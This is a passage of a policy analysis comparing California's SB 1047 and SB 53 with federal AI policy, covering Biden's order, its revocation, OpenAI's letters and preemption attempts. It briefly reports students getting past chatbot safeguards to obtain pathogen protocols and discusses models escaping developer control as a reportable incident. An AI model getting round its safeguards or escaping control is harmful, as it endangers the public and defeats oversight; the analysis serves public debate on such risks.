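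Wiener also pointed out that the bill addressed the same types of risk as Biden's order. This overlap shows that the risks are national, but it does not show that only the federal government may act on them. A cyberattack that blacked out Los Angeles would be both a national security matter and a state emergency, and state officials would have to deal with it. A state duty to test models also would not have stopped federal diplomats from negotiating about them.

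The Clean Air Act complicates Lofgren and Eshoo's argument. Air pollution also crosses state borders and cars are sold nationwide, so the federal interest in car emissions may be as large as it is in frontier AI. Yet when Congress passed a law on car emissions, it chose to leave room for California's stricter rules. It had passed no safety rules on frontier AI for California to defer to.

As an alternative for weapons of mass destruction, Lofgren and Eshoo proposed federal controls on the physical tools needed to make them. Such controls are a sensible precaution against engineered pathogens and would work whichever AI model a terrorist used. They would do little against a cyberattack on a power grid, which needs only a computer.

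### Expertise and authority

OpenAI listed the federal bodies it had in mind: the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, NIST and the AI Safety Institute, the National Security Council, and the defence and intelligence agencies. California could not have matched them. The AI Safety Institute, for example, worked with the nuclear weapons laboratories.

But none of these bodies was using its expertise to enforce a safety standard, whereas SB 1047 would have let California's attorney general enforce one.

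Wiener replied to OpenAI that its letter did not criticise "a single provision of the bill", PYMNTS reported. He was nearly right, because although OpenAI mentioned the safety protocols, the attorney general's powers and the Board of Frontier Models, it objected to a state running them and not to what they would do. In his answer to Lofgren, Wiener noted that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recommended a stricter rule to the US Senate in 2023, which would require companies to get a licence before developing or releasing a powerful model. A California State Assembly analysis stressed that SB 1047 did not create a licensing regime. OpenAI was therefore asking California to defer to a federal regulator that did not exist and that, under Altman's plan, would have had greater powers than the state.

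### Whether developers had to obey NIST

Lofgren's most specific complaint was that the bill required firms "to adhere to voluntary guidance" from industry and NIST that "does not yet exist". Sunny Gandhi responded in *Setting the Record Straight*, written on behalf of Encode Justice, a youth advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill. Gandhi said the eight House members had repeated the claim, and called it wrong because the bill did not require developers to follow the guidance and NIST had released some in July.

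Whether Lofgren's first point is accurate depends on the version of the bill. The draft of 16 April 2024 required developers to "implement all covered guidance" before they began training. Covered guidance meant relevant guidance from NIST and the planned Frontier Model Division, along with industry best practices. Developers also had to apply all of it when deciding whether a model was safe enough to be exempt from most of the bill's duties. Lofgren's description fits that draft well, but she did not say which version she had reviewed.

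Under the final text, a developer "shall consider" industry best practices and applicable guidance from the institute, NIST, the state's Government Operations Agency and other reputable bodies. Operators of computing clusters would have had the same duty, but their list omitted the state agency. Lofgren's description is therefore wrong about the version Newsom vetoed.

A duty to consider guidance is weaker than a duty to obey it, but it is still a legal duty. Suppose NIST advised developers to check whether a customer could remove a model's safeguards with a small amount of extra training. A developer could have read the advice and used a different test that it thought suited its model better. If it had never read the advice, it would have broken the law. If it had read the advice but skipped the test for no good reason, the attorney general could have used the omission to argue that it had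 not taken reasonable care.

Lofgren also wrote that the bill based its liability provisions on guidance that was still hypothetical. The final text did not directly base liability on federal guidance, since such guidance was not among the four considerations it listed for judging reasonable care.

SB 1047 would have placed a stricter duty on the state than on developers, because the state's rules for auditors and its guidance on avoiding critical harm had to be consistent with guidance from NIST and the institute. In this respect the bill did defer to Washington, since California's officials could not have contradicted federal technical advice even when they thought it mistaken. The arrangement would have prevented much of the fragmentation that OpenAI feared. It would also have let a new administration influence California's safety advice by rewriting the federal guidance.

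### What NIST had published by August 2024

Gandhi's second argument was that NIST had already released guidance. That guidance, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, was a draft that the AI Safety Institute issued in July 2024 for public comment until 9 September. Wiener described it more accurately, calling it "a detailed draft" and acknowledging that NIST had not issued a final version.

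The draft set out seven voluntary goals for developers:

- anticipate how people might misuse a planned model
- make a plan for managing that risk
- protect the model from theft
- measure the risk of misuse
- manage the risk before releasing the model
- look for misuse after release and respond to it
- give the public suitable information about the risk

SB 1047 followed almost the same sequence as the draft, from protecting the weights before training to reporting incidents after release. A developer that followed the draft would have prepared much of what the bill required. The main difference was enforcement, because nobody could have sued a developer for ignoring the draft.

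NIST had also published a guide to the risks of generative AI that month. According to Wiener, it listed help with weapons of mass destruction as a concern and recommended that developers test for it. Lofgren and Eshoo themselves praised NIST's earlier AI risk management framework as a major milestone. Given all this work, the phrase "does not yet exist" was too strong.

Lofgren made a stronger point when she wrote that no standardised evaluations let a developer confirm "with confidence" that a model could cause a critical harm. The July draft advised developers to measure misuse risk but included no test with an agreed pass mark. The institute's first published results, in November 2024, were not enough to show which of two models was better at hacking.

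Wiener answered that a legislature that waits for completely clear standards will never legislate, and that a law referring to evolving guidance can improve as the guidance does. This argument works well for the duties of reasonable care, because a court could have judged a developer by what was known at the time. It works less well for the release ban, because a careful developer with no reliable test could have unknowingly violated its literal terms.

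The immaturity of the science is a poor reason for a state to defer to Washington. If the danger could not be measured well enough to write a state law, Congress would have the same problem. At most, this is a reason for every legislature to wait. The best version of the argument is that Congress should first fund the science through the institute and then regulate based on what the institute learns, but this depends on Congress doing both.

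### A patchwork of state laws

OpenAI warned that "a patchwork of state laws" would slow innovation and weaken American influence over global standards. It compared AI to the telephone and the internet, which it said the federal government mainly regulates.

When OpenAI wrote its letter, California's was the only bill of this kind close to becoming law, and there was no federal safety standard for it to differ from. The internet is also a poor example of state restraint. In his reply to Lofgren, Wiener listed data privacy, social media and net neutrality (the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic equally) as subjects California had legislated on because Congress had not. He wrote the state's net neutrality law.

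OpenAI saw a role for states in dealing with deepfakes and bias in hiring. But state laws on those subjects can also fragment the market, and they affect far more companies, including small ones that sell a recruitment tool in all fifty states. A frontier developer that can spend $100 million on one training run can much more easily pay lawyers to compare two sets of rules. The fragmentation argument therefore applies less to SB 1047 than to the laws OpenAI was willing to accept.

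Gandhi added that Congress could end any patchwork of state laws at any time by passing a law that overrode them. This is correct, but passing such a law takes time and votes, and companies would have had to comply with the state rules in the meantime. The worry that other states would follow California was also reasonable, as the broader first version of New York's RAISE Act showed.

Lofgren and Eshoo saw some role for California. They supported the bill's whistleblower protections and its plan for a public computing cluster, and they welcomed the amendments requiring developers to publish more. They objected mainly to the provisions that controlled developers' conduct and made them liable for it.

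### What Newsom's veto message argued

The Senate sent the bill to Newsom by 29 votes to 9, according to *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office. Roll Call reported that Newsom vetoed it at the urging of critics who included members of Congress. His veto message does not mention their letters, and he disagreed with them on the central question of whether California should defer to Washington.

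Newsom (2024) disagreed with people who thought that California had no role in regulating AI's implications for national security. He wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially "absent federal action by Congress", provided that it was based on evidence. He also wrote that the state could not afford to wait for a catastrophe, that developers must adopt safety protocols, and that bad actors should face severe and enforceable consequences.

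Governor Newsom objected to the bill's design. It used size and cost to decide which models to cover, so he argued that it might miss smaller, specialised models that were just as dangerous and give the public a false sense of security. He also said it ignored whether anyone was using a model in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data, and so applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. Much the same criticism applied to Biden's order, because its reporting scheme also relied on training compute.

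Newsom cited the AI Safety Institute as an example of the right approach, writing that it was developing guidance on national security risks "informed by evidence-based approaches". He also cited the risk analyses that his own agencies were carrying out under a state order of September 2023. The passage could be read as a reason to wait for federal experts, and it comes close to Lofgren's point about immature science. But SB 1047 already required developers to consider the institute's guidance and required the state's own guidance to be consistent with it, and Newsom did not explain why that was not enough. Perhaps he thought the evidence should come before the statute and help to determine its thresholds, which would fit his demand for an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems.

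In his veto message, Governor Newsom mentioned neither Executive Order 14110 nor the reporting rule that BIS had proposed eighteen days earlier. He did not give duplication of federal requirements as a reason for the veto. The only missing federal action he treated as significant was action by Congress.

In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, a statement from his office, Senator Scott Wiener replied that Newsom's veto message criticised the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. He called any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd", and complained that the governor's office had not raised these points while there was still time to amend it. The complaint about contradictory criticism is partly unfair, because a law can cover some models it shouldn't and miss others it should. The complaint about timing is stronger,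 since the compute threshold had been in the bill for months.

Lofgren praised the veto the same day, saying in House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024) that the issue "should be handled at the federal level" and that "Congress and the Administration are both moving on AI governance". Newsom had not endorsed her view that the issue should be handled federally.

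### What Congress did

The administration was acting, as the BIS proposal showed. OpenAI had also named three bills in Congress that it supported, presenting them as part of "a series of bills to regulate frontier AI models". By its description, the Future of AI Innovation Act would have given congressional backing to the AI Safety Institute, the CREATE AI Act would have widened access to research resources, and the third would have improved AI education. As described, none of them would have required a developer to test a model or withhold a dangerous one, so even if Congress had passed all three, SB 1047's main duties would have had no federal equivalent.

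Congress did not put the institute into law. The Senate Commerce Committee approved the Future of AI Innovation Act at the end of July 2024, and the House Science Committee approved the AI Advancement and Reliability Act in September, but both bills expired when that Congress ended on 3 January 2025. The institute continued to depend on the Commerce Department's support and on yearly funding. On 20 January, Trump revoked the order under which it had been working.

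Wiener had predicted something like this. He told Lofgren that, apart from the law to ban TikTok, Congress had passed no major technology legislation "since computers used floppy disks". This was close to true of binding rules for technology companies, but too sweeping if it included research and funding, because Lofgren and Eshoo had helped write the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which led to NIST's risk framework. They could cite years of work on AI, including fifteen committee hearings since 2019 that dealt largely with its risks, but no bill that would soon have done what SB 1047 did.

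After Newsom's veto, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote to Pelosi and other members of Congress who had asked for it. The group urged them to lead on a national AI policy, starting with the parts of SB 1047 they had said they supported, such as whistleblower protection (MacKenzie, in *ARI Urges California Members to Lead on AI Following SB 1047 Veto*). In late June 2026, almost two years after Lofgren's first letter, Roll Call reported that the House Science Committee had advanced a measure on a federal AI security centre.

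By then Congress had also considered blocking state AI laws without setting federal rules in their place. In 2025 House Republicans added a moratorium on such laws to a budget bill, and Representative Doris Matsui of Sacramento led California colleagues in opposing it, according to her office. They said it would endanger state protections for artists, workers and patients, and called on Congress to write bipartisan legislation instead.

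## The revocation of the federal order and the case for SB 53

OpenAI and the members of Congress who opposed SB 1047 had asked California to defer to the federal action they expected. Congress had passed no such legislation when Trump returned to office, and on his first day he revoked Executive Order 14110, which had come closest to a federal scheme for frontier models.

### What ended on 20 January 2025

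The White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) revoked Biden's AI order in one line, the 59th in a list of 78 presidential actions that Trump revoked at once. The neighbouring entries are an order about COVID-19 vaccination of federal workers and one about sanctions in the West Bank. The opening section justifies the revocations with complaints about diversity programmes, immigration and climate policy, and does not mention AI. Agencies got no transition period.

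Trump gave his reasons for revoking the AI order three days later in Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The new order made it federal policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and gave three presidential advisers 180 days, until 22 July, to write an action plan. The same advisers had to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and identify any actions that might obstruct the new policy. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions, as far as the law allowed.

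Executive Order 14179 contained no duties for developers. Nothing in it required a company to test a model or tell the government about one.

### The unfinished reporting rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) had proposed its quarterly reporting rule to carry out Biden's order. Comments closed on 11 October 2024, and the bureau did not finish the rule in the 101 days left before the inauguration. The rule was still among the bureau's planned regulations in late December, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews New Emerging Tech Controls, AI Chip Rule* (2024).

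After the revocation, BIS still listed the rule at the "final rule stage" in its spring 2025 agenda, which Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025) covered that September. The entry is weak evidence that BIS meant to go ahead, since agencies often carry old items from one agenda to the next. But it suggests that eight months after the revocation, BIS had neither issued the rule nor formally withdrawn it.

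After 20 January, BIS could probably still have surveyed frontier developers, but it no longer had to. Its power to demand information came from section 705 of the Defense Production Act, and both of Trump's orders left agencies' statutory authority intact. Biden's order had directed the use of that power on AI developers and set the definitions and thresholds.

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 before regular reporting began, so the practical loss was limited. In almost fifteen months, the federal scheme had produced one mandatory survey and one proposed rule.

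### What outlasted the order

Much of the federal government's work on frontier AI had a separate legal basis.

| Federal activity | Basis | After the revocation |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' reports to BIS | Biden's order, using the Defense Production Act | No instruction to collect them, though the power remained |
| NIST's guidance on AI safety | Deadlines in Biden's order, plus NIST's general role in standards | Open to review under Executive Order 14179 |
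| Federal testing of models | Agreements with developers | Continued, under the institute's new name |
| Identity checks on foreign cloud customers | Executive Order 13984 of 2021 | Order still in force, rule never finished |
| Emergency over foreign cyberattacks | Executive Order 13694 of 2015 | Still in effect |
| Export controls | Export control law | Unchanged |
| The companies' 2023 promises | The companies' word | Unaffected |

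Biden's AI order had amended the 2015 order that declared the cyber emergency, so the emergency's status needed clarifying. Trump wrote to the Speaker of the House on 17 March 2025 that the emergency "remains in effect", in a letter printed with the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025).

Export controls turned out to be the strongest of the surviving federal powers. Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* that Anthropic needed the Commerce Department's permission to restore its two suspended models in 2026. Biden's order had never given officials that kind of control over a model. But everything that survived depended on officials choosing to act or companies choosing to cooperate. No federal rule required frontier developers to test their models or report on them regularly.

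### Orders, rules and statutes

One argument for state legislation is that it is harder to undo than an executive order. A president can revoke an order by signing another one, but repealing a California statute takes a bill passed by both houses and either the governor's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house to override a veto. Biden's AI order lasted 448 days. SB 53 took 265 days from introduction to signature, and its opponents would have to go through the same process to repeal it.

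A finished BIS rule would have fallen somewhere in between. To withdraw a final rule, an agency normally has to propose the change, take comments and give reasons, which can take a year or more. In Executive Order 14179, Trump told agencies that could not finish rescinding an action immediately to grant "all available exemptions" in the meantime. If BIS had completed its rule in December 2024, companies might have stayed formally subject to it while filing nothing.

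The argument shows that statutes outlast executive orders, but not that states should write them. An Act of Congress requiring developers to report would also have survived the change of president. The case for a state law therefore depends on the further premise that Congress was not going to pass one, which was easy to defend by 2025.

Congress can also preempt a state statute, a risk that a federal statute does not face. House Republicans tried to block state AI laws in 2025 with a moratorium, but the Senate removed it from the budget bill by 99 votes to 1 at the start of July. SB 53 is therefore well protected against a president acting alone, but much less so if Congress cooperates.

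The durability of a statute also makes it harder to update. The Commerce Department could have changed the 10^26 threshold in Biden's order on its own, but changing the one in SB 53 takes another bill. That matters because models have changed so much in two years.

### Whether anyone could have known

The revocation was foreseeable when California debated SB 1047. In February 2024, Wiener called the future of Biden's AI order "in doubt", and the Republican Party's platform, adopted that July, promised to repeal it. OpenAI and the House Democrats wrote their letters in August. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, about five weeks before an election that would decide whether the order survived.

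The order's weakness did not directly undercut Lofgren and Eshoo's argument, because they had asked California to defer to federal legislative efforts. Congress's failure to pass binding rules for frontier developers did undercut it. The order's weakness weakened OpenAI's argument more, because its letter listed the administration's actions as reasons to leave the subject to the federal government.

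If Newsom had signed SB 1047, it would have taken effect on 1 January 2025, less than three weeks before the revocation. Its duties on developers would have continued, though the new administration could have influenced the state's guidance by rewriting NIST's own.

### The working group's evidence

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced a group of experts to study frontier models. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley led the group. Their task included the "trajectory analysis" of AI's capabilities and risks that Newsom had found missing from SB 1047. They released a draft in March 2025 and the final report on 17 June.

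The report recommended the "trust, but verify" approach that SB 53 later took, though it endorsed no particular bill. It also found that in just the three months since its draft, evidence had grown that models could help novices with weapons of mass destruction and that people could lose control of models. Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* quotes that finding as the main reason for acting.

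The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) describes a classroom exercise at MIT in which students with no specialised training got past chatbots' safeguards and, within an hour, obtained the names of four potential pandemic pathogens and protocols for making them. It also reports that in 2022 researchers altered a drug-design system to reward toxicity, and within six hours it had generated 40,000 potential chemical warfare agents.

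These examples support concern about AI better than they support SB 53. The committee's account of the MIT exercise does not compare the chatbots with an ordinary internet search, and producing a pathogen takes much more than a protocol. The drug-design system was a specialised tool, and SB 53 covers only general-purpose models. The working group's point about growing evidence is stronger because it drew on developers' reports of sharp increases in dangerous abilities.

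### What California said about Washington

Wiener introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025, thirteen days before Trump took office, so the bill did not begin as a response to the revocation. The Senate passed it 37–0, and the version that reached the Assembly in the summer was still officially titled as a bill about a public computing cluster, foundation models and whistleblowers. Wiener added provisions on published safety protocols and incident reports only in July, after the working group had reported.

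His argument had changed since he introduced SB 1047, when federal weakness was central to it. When he announced the July amendments, he mentioned Washington mainly to welcome the Senate's 99–1 vote, saying that SB 53 "builds on this vote for accountability". In his author's statement in the Assembly analysis, he quoted the working group's view that California had "a unique opportunity" to support frontier AI while addressing its risks, but did not mention the revoked order.

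The Legislature did not mention federal inaction in SB 53. None of the law's sixteen opening findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), refers to Congress, the president or Biden's order. The closest the findings come to identifying a gap is the statement that, although major developers had voluntarily published safety frameworks, "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient".

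Newsom made a similar argument when he signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, saying it balanced protecting the public with letting the industry grow. Congress had still not acted, and he had accepted in his SB 1047 veto message that this could justify a California-only approach.

The drafters may have had a tactical reason for leaving Washington out of the findings. A law justified by a federal gap looks redundant once a later president fills the gap, and a hostile president could answer that the gap is deliberate. A law justified by risks to Californians avoids both problems. The revocation helped SB 53 politically more than it shaped the bill's text. Opponents could no longer claim that the bill duplicated Biden's order, and deferring to Washington became much harder to recommend.

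### What SB 53 requires

A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". It must describe how the company decides whether a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside evaluators, how it protects unreleased weights and how it responds to incidents. The company must review the framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

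Every frontier developer must also publish a short report when it releases a new model, including the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must add summaries of their risk assessments and say how far outsiders were involved in them. Many companies already publish a "system card" with each model, and a card that contains the required information meets the requirement.

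The duty to *follow* the framework is the most demanding part. If a company promises in its framework that an outside laboratory will test every new model for help with biological weapons before release, skipping the test to beat a competitor breaks the law, even if the model is harmless. If the company promises only to consult outside experts "where appropriate", it can skip the test with little legal risk. The bill prescribed no particular standards for these plans, according to the July analysis, and the enacted text has the same basic design. A careful company can therefore end up with stricter legal duties than a careless one. The ban on materially false or misleading statements about risk limits this problem but does not remove it.

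The two California measures compare as follows.

| Subject | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Write, follow and publish one before training | Write, follow and publish one (large developers) |
| Duty of care | Take reasonable care; withhold a model that poses an unreasonable risk | None beyond following the company's own framework |
| Shutdown | Be able to shut the model down | No duty |
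| Cluster operators | Identify their largest customers | No duty |
| Outside checks | Audit every year from 2026 | Describe any use of outside evaluators |
| Main harm covered | Mass casualties, or $500 million of damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
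| Maximum civil penalty | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

SB 53 is weaker than SB 1047 on almost every point compared. Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom's Decision* states that SB 53 creates no new liability for harm caused by AI. It is stronger on disclosure because, unlike SB 1047, it lets the state seek up to $1 million from a developer that fails to publish its framework, without having to show harm.

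### What the Legislature removed

The July 2025 version of SB 53 was stronger than the law Newsom signed. It counted any theft of a frontier model's weights as a critical safety incident, while the final text counts a theft only if it results in death or bodily injury. The Legislature also dropped property damage from the kinds of harm that make a loss of control reportable.

The developer in the earlier example discovered on 10 February 2027 that someone had copied its weights. SB 1047 would have required a report to the attorney general by 13 February, and the July draft of SB 53 by 25 February. The enacted law requires a report only if the theft leads to injury or death, and by then a warning is of limited use. Reporting the theft would have been easy for the company and valuable to the police, so dropping this requirement is the hardest change to justify.

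The Assembly committee had also proposed yearly outside audits, starting in 2030 to give the auditing profession time to grow, and a duty for developers to disclose whether they could shut down their models, but neither became a requirement. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that technology industry lobbying had weakened the bill.

SB 53 also does not require developers to report much of what BIS would have collected, such as planned training runs, large computing clusters and who holds a model's weights. But it resembles Biden's order more than SB 1047 did, because it works mostly through disclosure. If the order had survived, a developer would have prepared much the same test results for BIS and for its public reports under SB 53. The complaint about duplicating federal requirements would therefore have applied more to SB 53 than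 to SB 1047.

### OpenAI's letter of August 2025

OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 by arguing that frontier safety belonged to the federal government. A year later, in a letter to Newsom dated 11 August 2025, its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, instead proposed that California treat a developer as complying with state requirements if it had signed a parallel framework, such as the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, or had made a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency (Lehane, 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*).

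He argued that overlapping rules would burden American companies while Chinese competitors ignored state law, and that federal bodies could run tests that "a state simply cannot do" because they had access to sensitive information and national security expertise. He also warned against an AI version of the California Environmental Quality Act, a 1970 law that many people blame for making housing hard to build. In a post the next day, OpenAI (2025) added that about 1,000 AI bills were moving through state legislatures that year.

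Lehane was right that California could not match federal testing. But a testing agreement with the federal centre did not require a company to publish a safety framework or report an incident, so a developer could have qualified for his proposed exemption without doing most of what SB 53 requires. The two arrangements complement each other, and Lehane proposed letting the weaker one replace the stronger. He also asked California to recognise companies when they signed an agreement, which is easier to check than whether they complied with it.

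The European code was a better candidate, since OpenAI said it already created requirements similar to those California was considering. But Wiener's office pointed out that European companies' safety plans go privately to a government agency, while SB 53 requires less detailed documents that anyone can read.

Lehane could name only a voluntary federal programme and a foreign code, whereas in 2024 OpenAI could have pointed to mandatory reporting under the Defense Production Act. The final SB 53 accepts federal equivalents for incident reporting, though on narrower terms than he proposed.

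Anthropic, which had also signed a testing agreement, endorsed SB 53 in September 2025. It said it would prefer federal rules to a patchwork of state ones, but that AI would advance before Washington reached agreement. Two trade groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed the July version of the bill, and the California Chamber of Commerce led a coalition that opposed it unless amended.

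### Deregulation as a federal choice

Critics of the state laws can reply that the lack of federal AI rules is deliberate. Trump repealed Biden's order after his party had promised to, and replaced it with a policy of American dominance in AI. In *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an order he issued that December, he described the repealed order as an "attempt to paralyze this industry". On this view, California is overriding a national decision that frontier developers should be free of such rules, rather than filling a gap.

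This is weak as a legal argument. A president's decision not to use a power to collect information is different from a federal law forbidding states to collect it. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), the Supreme Court held that the Coast Guard's decision not to require propeller guards on motorboats did not block a state lawsuit over a boat without one. The Coast Guard had at least considered the safety question and had the power to regulate, whereas no agency in 2025 had clear authority to set safety standards for frontier models.

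The objection is stronger politically. Voters in 2024 chose a president whose party had promised this repeal, and a state as large as California can in practice set rules for the whole country. But Congress makes national law, and the Senate had just refused almost unanimously to stop states from regulating AI. That vote did not endorse SB 53, and some senators may only have disliked how the moratorium was drafted, but it makes it hard to claim that the nation had decided against state rules.

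Federal policy has not stayed hands-off. The Congressional Research Service describes a shift in focus from AI safety under Biden to AI security under Trump. It says the government relies largely on voluntary evaluations and existing powers. In June 2026 the government used one of those powers against Anthropic with almost no notice. A developer might reasonably prefer published duties it can plan for.

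The objection does limit what California can claim. "Somebody has to act" is a poor argument when the federal government has considered acting and decided not to. The state has to show that its rules are worth having on their merits, and the Legislature at least argues this way in its findings, which do not mention the federal government.

### Whether the gap qualifies California to fill it

A state does not gain expertise when a federal scheme ends. If it regulates without that expertise, it could give the public false confidence or impose costs without making anyone safer.

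This objection would have weighed heavily against the first drafts of SB 1047, which would have created a new rule-writing office. SB 53 demands much less of officials. Companies write their own frameworks and must publish them, so researchers, journalists and rival companies can do much of the checking for broken promises. But outsiders can judge only what a company discloses. If a company says it ran a test it promised in its framework, someone with access to its records has to verify that, and SB 53 provides neither an auditor nor a state tester.

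The revocation also changed the standard for judging California's competence. In August 2024, opponents could compare a small state office with a growing federal institute and an expected federal reporting rule. A year later, the realistic alternative to a modest state law was voluntary testing, with no binding duty to publish or report anything. To improve on that, California only needed to be able to read what companies sent it and sue any that lied. Its attorney general has long experience suing companies that mislead the public.

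## SB 53's acceptance of federal equivalents and the push for one national rule

Critics of SB 1047 complained that developers would have to answer to both the state and federal governments. SB 53 partly addresses this, as the earlier bill did not, by letting California accept compliance with a federal standard in place of compliance with its own. This covers only the duty to report safety incidents, and the federal government has not yet produced a standard that would qualify. Meanwhile, Trump and members of Congress have tried to stop states from making their own rules, a more direct way to get a single national set.

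### How the equivalence clause works

The clause is in section 22757.13, which also contains the duty to report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. Under the text that AGORA reproduces, the substitution works as follows:

1. The Office of Emergency Services may adopt a regulation designating a federal law, regulation or guidance document. Nothing obliges it to.
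2. The document must set standards for reporting critical safety incidents that are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's. It must also be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk.
3. A developer that wants to use the federal standard declares this to the office.
4. From then on, the state treats the developer as complying with section 22757.13 to the extent that it meets the federal standard.
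5. The arrangement ends when the developer withdraws its declaration or the office revokes the designation, which it must do if the document stops meeting the tests.

A developer that opts in to the federal standard and then fails to meet it breaks California law. Suppose the federal standard required reports within ten days, and a developer that had declared its intent to follow it discovered on 10 February that a model had escaped its control and injured someone. A report on 23 February would meet California's ordinary deadline of 25 February, but it would be three days late under the federal standard, so the developer would be in breach of SB 53. Opting in makes sense mainly for a company that must file the federal report anyway.

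Because guidance documents can qualify as federal equivalents, California could enforce federal advice that no federal agency can enforce. This would apply only to developers that volunteer, but a developer that had volunteered would have to withdraw its declaration before it could ignore the advice.

Accepting federal equivalents might leave California with less information. The federal document does not have to require any report to the state, so the office might never see an incident that a developer had reported to Washington. From January 2027 the office must publish yearly anonymised figures on the incidents it has reviewed, which would omit any incident reported only to Washington. SB 53 lets state officials pass incident reports to the federal government, but it cannot make federal officials share theirs with the state.

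*California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a note from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, calls the clause a "safe harbor". The label is fair, but the protection is narrow because the federal standard replaces only section 22757.13. A developer using it would still have to meet SB 53's other requirements.

The Office of Emergency Services does not appear to have designated any federal equivalent by early December 2026. It had no obvious candidate, since no federal rule required frontier developers to report safety incidents. The state was also still settling basic questions, and in November Singer and colleagues were advising it on how detailed developers' frameworks should be.

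### Whether the 2024 reporting rule would have qualified

If BIS had finished its quarterly reporting rule in December 2024 and Trump had left it in place, the Office of Emergency Services would have had a binding federal regulation covering much the same companies to consider as an equivalent.

The rule would probably have met the purpose requirement, since BIS wanted the results of tests for biological and cyber dangers, which are among the risks SB 53 covers.

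BIS's proposed reporting rule would have failed SB 53's incident-reporting test. In the earlier example of the stolen weights, the next quarterly notice was due 64 days after the discovery and might not have had to mention the theft. BIS could have asked about incidents in its follow-up questions, but it is hard to call that a reporting standard, let alone one equivalent to SB 53's 15-day deadline.

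BIS could have fixed this with a paragraph requiring prompt reports of the events on California's list. Even then, SB 53's clause on federal equivalents would not have covered the security descriptions and safety test results, where the two schemes actually overlapped. SB 53 does not count sending those to a federal agency as compliance. The omission is defensible, because California's documents are mainly meant for the public to read and BIS would have kept its files confidential.

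### Whether the voluntary testing of 2026 would qualify

Voluntary federal standards can qualify under the clause because it covers guidance documents. The testing agreements between the federal centre and developers do not qualify, because an agreement with one company is not a law, a regulation or guidance. OpenAI had asked in August 2025 for roughly this kind of agreement to count.

The framework that the White House finished in August 2026 under Executive Order 14409 might count as a guidance document. It might also partly meet the test about purpose, because it concerns cyber abilities and SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. But section 22757.13 deals with what developers do after an incident, and the framework is a scheme for examining models before release, so it does not qualify unless its unpublished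 text includes a duty to report incidents.

Secrecy would cause trouble even if the text did include one. The office would have to adopt a public regulation declaring that a document nobody outside the scheme could read was at least as strict as California's law. Rival companies and the public could not check that claim, and the office might not be able to either.

### What SB 1047 did with federal standards

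SB 1047 would have required the state and developers to take federal standards into account, but a developer could not have satisfied a state duty by submitting the corresponding federal filing.

The two bills therefore suit different federal approaches. SB 1047's approach works when the federal government publishes good technical advice but makes no binding rules, as was more or less the case in August 2024. SB 53's clause is useful only if the federal government sets a proper standard for reporting incidents, but California loses nothing by including it.

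SB 53 kept the rest of SB 1047's structure. Its duties are cumulative with those under other laws, it gives way where federal law preempts it, and it does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. The federal contract exception is wider than SB 1047's, which left whistleblower protections in place. The Legislature also barred cities and counties from adopting their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. Some members of Congress want to restrict the states in much the same way, presumably for the same reason.

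### Attempts to override state law

The table lists the main federal efforts since 2025.

| Effort | State laws affected | Duration | Position by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium in the 2025 budget bill | Most laws restricting AI models or systems | Ten years, then a proposed five | Senate removed it in July 2025 |
| Executive order, December 2025 | Laws that federal officials consider burdensome | No end date | Cannot cancel a state law by itself |
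| White House legislative framework, March 2026 | Laws that burden AI development | Left to Congress | Congress has not enacted it |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Laws that specifically regulate model development | Three years | Sponsors reworked its main safety provisions into the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New state duties on transparency, audits and incident reports | No limit in the sponsors' summary | Sponsors still revising it in November |
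| Senate negotiators' draft, September 2026 | State AI laws | Not reported | Not enacted |

The 2025 moratorium was the broadest proposal. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes it as barring states from enforcing laws that limited, restricted or regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, while letting them keep laws that promoted AI. SB 53 would have been unenforceable, as would many laws on hiring software and other uses unrelated to catastrophes.

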